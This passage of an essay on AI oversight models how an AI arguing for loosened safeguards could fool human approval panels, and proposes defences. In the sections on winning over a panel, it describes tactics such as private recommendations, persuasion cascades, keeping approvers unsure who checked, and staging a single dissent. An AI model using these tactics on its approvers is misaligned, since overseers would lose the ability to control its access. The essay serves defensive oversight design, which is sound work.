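| Both of two named approvers | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| Three of five named approvers | 0.12% | 1.11% |
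| All five named approvers | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

The shared argument makes almost no difference when any of the forty can act, because somebody would probably have approved the request anyway, but it accounts for most of the risk with small panels. Moving from two approvers to a unanimous five cuts the risk only from 1.25% to 1.00%, and it blocks about half of the good requests that two approvers would have granted. Halving c would cut the two approvers' risk to 0.75%, which is lower than adding any number of approvers could bring it.

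Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same limit in cryptography. Encryption software needs large prime numbers and tests each candidate with a random check that catches a non-prime at least three quarters of the time. After 64 checks, a non-prime should get through less than once in 10^38 attempts. But there is about a 1 in 4 trillion chance that a memory fault during a month of use will make the program accept every number. Error-correcting memory reduces that risk, but more checks don't, because they all run on the faulty program.

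### When a unanimous yes is weaker than a split vote

Under ancient Jewish law, the Sanhedrin acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all its judges voted to convict. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* explains this rule as a defence against a ruler who controls the judges. Such judges would all vote to convict whether or not the defendant was guilty, so their agreement is not evidence of guilt. A single vote to acquit suggests that the judges were free to disagree, which makes the other votes more credible.

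A panel of approvers can face a similar problem. Suppose five approvers each recognise 80% of good requests and independently approve 2% of harmful ones. In 1% of cases, good and harmful alike, an AI's argument convinces all five. All five then approve a good request about 33% of the time and a harmful one about 1% of the time, so a unanimous yes favours "good" by about 33 to 1:

(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.8⁵) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02⁵) ≈ 33

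A four-to-one vote can't happen if the argument has convinced everyone. It means that four people independently approved the request, which is very unlikely if the request is harmful. The vote therefore favours "good" by about 500,000 to 1:

(5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) / (5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98) ≈ 520,000

With these error rates, a unanimous yes is weaker evidence than a split vote once c exceeds about one in 1.6 million. But the split vote has a very large advantage only if the argument never fails to persuade. If it persuades each person only 90% of the time, it often leaves one dissenter by chance.

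| Votes in favour, out of five | No shared argument | Argument convinces everyone | Argument convinces each person 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 million to 1 | 33 to 1 | 56 to 1 |
| 4 | 520,000 to 1 | 520,000 to 1 | 125 to 1 |
| 3 | 2,700 to 1 | 2,700 to 1 | 250 to 1 |

Each person recognises a good request 80% of the time. If the misleading argument convinces each of them less often than that, a unanimous yes is again the stronger evidence. So unanimity is suspicious only when a misleading argument is more convincing than an honest case usually is.

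This doesn't mean a company should copy the Sanhedrin. If one request in twenty is harmful, only about one in 640 unanimously approved requests is. Refusing them all would block a third of good requests, and would be worthwhile only if a false approval were more than about 635 times as bad as a false refusal.

The rule would also be easy to get around. Dewan argues that it deters a ruler because faking a dissent is hard. The Sanhedrin recorded each judge's reasons and reconsidered the case overnight, so a planted dissenter would have had to defend an opinion that others would examine. An AI could avoid this difficulty by persuading four approvers and leaving the fifth alone, which is less work than persuading all five. An honest approver might also vote no just to get a good request through, and the company's records would no longer show what people thought.

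When everyone approves a dangerous request, a better response is to have someone who hasn't seen the AI's argument check it as well. The company could reserve this for cases where a mistake would do serious damage, such as giving the system a password to the payments database.

### How an AI could win over a panel

Economists have studied how someone who controls the evidence can persuade a group. In *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, Bardhi and Guo (2018) consider a persuader who decides in advance what each voter will learn in each situation. The voters know this policy and follow the persuader's recommendation only if they benefit from it on average.

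Suppose half of all requests are good, and three approvers, who must all agree, consider approving a harmful request 2, 5 and 10 times as bad as approving a good one is good. The strictest will follow the AI's recommendations only if at least ten in every eleven recommended requests are good. The AI can recommend every good request and up to one in ten harmful ones before the strictest approver stops following it. The other two would have accepted more harmful requests, so the strictest approver protects all three.

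If fewer approvals are enough, the result depends on whether the approvers can see what the AI told the others. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the AI can get through.

| Approvals needed from three | Everyone sees the AI's recommendations | Each person sees only their own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 20% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |

Private recommendations are so effective because an approver's choice matters only when the request is exactly one approval short. Suppose two of three people must approve. The AI nearly always recommends approval to all three, even when the request is harmful. Occasionally it recommends approval to only two, mostly when the request is good. An approver who considers only the cases where their own vote is decisive will therefore conclude that the request is probably good. Asking people to imagine being decisive helps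 against the unilateralist's curse, but it does not help here.

Few real approvers reason this way, and they rarely know how an AI chooses what to tell them, so "nearly 100%" is what a perfect persuader could achieve in theory. The direction of the result is still useful, and Bardhi and Guo take it as an argument for unanimity when someone can privately persuade the voters with evidence about every aspect of a project. In *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, Li and Xu (2024) let the persuader lie about the evidence and still find that, when everyone must agree, only the person least likely to accept has to be persuaded.

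However, in Bardhi and Guo's model, reading the evidence takes no time or effort. Real approvers are busy and may rely on a colleague who has already read it. Caillaud and Tirole (2007), in *Consensus Building*, show how a persuader can use this to start a "persuasion cascade", in which persuading one member leads the others to agree.

Suppose a product manager and a security manager must both approve a request, and each approves if they think it is more likely than not to meet their own standards. The product manager puts that chance at 60%. The security manager puts it at 40%, because their standards are stricter: any request that meets them also meets the product manager's. If the AI shows its evidence to the security manager, it gets approval 40% of the time. If it shows the evidence only to the product manager, and the product manager finds that the request meets their standards, the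 security manager's estimate rises to 40/60, or 67%, and they approve without seeing the evidence. The AI then gets approval 60% of the time, and a third of the approved requests fail the security manager's standards.

A persuader therefore often does best by approaching the most favourable member whose judgment the strictest member trusts, rather than the strictest member. Someone who approves everything is no use for this, because colleagues learn nothing from their approval.

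Caillaud and Tirole also show that a persuader can gain by keeping members unsure about who has checked. Suppose both managers start at 40%, and learning that one had checked and approved would raise the other's estimate to 70%. The persuader secretly asks one manager to check 71% of the time and otherwise asks neither. A manager who isn't asked thinks it likely enough that the other has checked, and so approves. The persuader wins approval 57% of the time instead of 40%, although nobody has checked in half of the approved cases. This stops working if the managers ask each other whether they have checked.

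Adding a second approver with a veto can even help the persuader. Suppose half of potential approvers examine every request and all approve the same 40%, while the rest approve a request only if a colleague has examined and approved it. A single approver chosen at random would grant 20% of requests, but two who must both agree would grant 30%. A company that adds a second approver should therefore require both to examine the request, or it may make approval easier.

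### Whether people advised by the same AI make the same mistakes

Advice from the same AI can make people's decisions more alike. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people tasks such as dividing money, choosing investments and forecasting share prices. People said which way they leaned, and some then chatted with an AI. The AI flattered them and gave 63% more arguments for their initial view than against it. Yet it brought people who had leaned opposite ways 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push them further apart.

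People can become more alike without making the same mistakes. On tasks with a correct answer, the AI improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so some people's answers probably became more alike because they became more accurate. If a company's approvers agree more often after it adopts an assistant, it can't tell from that alone whether they are better informed or all being misled.

How many mistakes people share may depend on when they get the AI's help. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Those who had an AI's help during training became more accurate, even when they later worked without it. But they shared more mistakes than novices who had its help only while diagnosing. In a second experiment, people who had help with earlier diagnoses shared fewer mistakes when they later worked without it. Approvers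 who learned their job from the company's assistant may therefore share some of its blind spots even when they decide without it.

Among experienced people, the effect may be small. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus before and after the release of ChatGPT. The forecasts moved towards what AI models predicted, but Spiro found that the forecasters' improved accuracy could explain the shift. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it is weak evidence that there was none. It also covered skilled forecasters in the first months after ChatGPT's release, when few people relied on AI as heavily as many staff do now.

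None of these experiments tested people deciding whether to loosen a safeguard, so c has to be measured. A company could send the same planted requests to two approvers, each with the AI's best case, and count how often both are fooled. If each independently had a 5% chance of approving a harmful request, both would approve about one in 400. A c of 1% would raise that to one in 80. At that rate, the company would need about 240 planted requests for a 95% chance of seeing even one joint failure, and more to rule out coincidence. Most companies will therefore have to protect their approvers' independence without knowing c exactly.

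### Approvers who haven't talked to the AI

The most direct remedy is to keep at least one approver away from the AI's argument. That person will know less, but can still make the company much safer. Suppose two approvers must agree, c is 1%, and each would otherwise approve 2% of harmful requests and 80% of good ones. If both talk to the AI, 1.04% of harmful requests get through. If one of them decides without talking to it, and as a result approves 5% of harmful requests and only 70% of good ones, 0.15% of harmful requests get through, about a seventh as many.

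The company would do better by letting both approvers talk to the AI only if the less informed approver would otherwise let through more than a third of harmful requests. Keeping that approver from talking to the AI does lower the share of good requests approved, from 64% to 56%.

That drawback could be larger where the AI knows much that the approver doesn't. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) argues that the benefit of an AI's help depends on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has and how they combine it with their own. In its application to data, AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. Caillaud and Tirole also find that, under fairly broad conditions, group members never gain by cutting off a persuader, but their model assumes the persuader supplies genuine evidence that members can check. An AI can supply false or selective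 evidence, which makes cutting it off more worthwhile.

The approver has to avoid the AI's argument as well as the chat window. Someone who never opens the chat can still hear the argument if the AI wrote the request or a colleague repeats its case. The company can give the approver the exact change and the relevant logs, and ask a member of staff to answer questions from the original records. This would take too long for a routine change, but an hour seems justified for a change to a filter on questions about making poisons.

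### Votes before discussion

Recording votes before discussion stops approvers from picking up one another's mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* analyses a forecasting tournament that suggests how much this matters. Pairs of forecasters on the same team, who saw each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training shared no extra mistakes. The teams may not have been assigned at random, so seeing each other's forecasts might not fully explain the difference.

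An increase of that size would matter little by itself. If two approvers each had a 2% error rate, the chance of both failing would rise from 0.04% to 0.046%, whereas the shared argument in the earlier example adds one percentage point. Recording votes early also doesn't protect against an argument that the AI has already given to everyone. It helps most when the AI has talked to one approver, who would otherwise persuade the others.

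Discussion can make a group's judgment more accurate. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) describes earlier work in which small groups discussed a question and agreed on an estimate. The average of those estimates was more accurate than the average of people's independent answers. So the panel should still discuss the request and vote again, and the company should keep both votes. Anyone who switches from no to yes should write down what changed their mind. If they all cite the AI's argument, someone else should check it.

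When approvers can't vote at the same time, they can follow the Sanhedrin and let the most junior vote first. Dewan explains that this stops junior judges from deferring to senior ones. It requires no extra resources, though junior approvers can still influence senior ones.

### A common record of what the AI said

A company can also record what the AI tells each approver and let all of them read the record. This would expose an AI that tells the security manager that a change is temporary and the product manager that it is permanent. It would also make it harder for the AI to let each approver believe that somebody else has done the checking. In the example based on Bardhi and Guo's model, making the recommendations public cuts the share of harmful requests that get two of three approvals from nearly 100% to 20%.

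The record gives no such benefit when all three must agree, since the share is 10% either way. It also doesn't help if the AI openly gives everyone the same wrong argument, and may make matters worse, because an approver who hadn't heard the argument can now read it. Approvers should therefore see the record only after their first vote, and the approver who decides without the AI should see it only after their final decision.

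Most approvers wouldn't have time to read months of conversations with an assistant, so the record they review should cover only conversations about the request. Staff may ask the assistant fewer candid questions if they know colleagues will read them, and some of those questions would have revealed problems.

### Separate sources of evidence

Approvers who read different evidence are less likely to make the same mistake. One could examine the system's log while another asks the engineer who maintains the safeguard. If the AI's argument relies on a contract, a third could call the customer to check whether it is out of date. This takes more work than having everyone read the AI's summary, and each approver sees only part of the evidence. An approver who has read only the log may miss a danger that is obvious from the contract.

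Bardhi and Guo also found that the persuader can no longer be certain of approval if the evidence shown to each voter can depend only on that voter's own area and approval doesn't have to be unanimous. All the voters then do better than when the persuader can use evidence from every area to influence everyone. A company could apply this by letting the AI give the security manager only security evidence and the lawyer only legal evidence. It would then need a person to notice problems that fall between the two areas.

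A second AI can be a poor substitute for a second source, because AI models tend to be wrong about the same things. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and cites earlier work that puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. In a test of 15 models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

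The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the chance agreement expected from their higher accuracy. A more capable second AI may therefore catch more errors overall but still miss the errors that the first AI missed, which are the ones that matter here.

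A human reviewer adds more independence than a second AI model, even when the human is no more accurate. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared judgments about AI safety. Human committees were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for a human and a model, and 0.60 for two different models. At least one of the two was right on about 78–79% of questions when a human was paired with a model, and on 75% when two models were paired. A company gets this modest advantage only if the human decides before reading the model's answer.

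If approvers consult several AIs, models from different developers are better than copies of one model. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had groups of models discuss problems, including whether an AI agent was hiding malicious behaviour. Discussion improved the answers of mixed groups but not of groups of copies of one model.

How a company presents the answers also matters. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from panels of AIs. A small panel improved their accuracy compared with a single AI, but a larger one did not improve it further. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. An approval form that shows "four of five models recommend approval" should therefore also show the fifth model's reasons. Even then, the approver should treat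 the four recommendations as closer to one opinion than to four.
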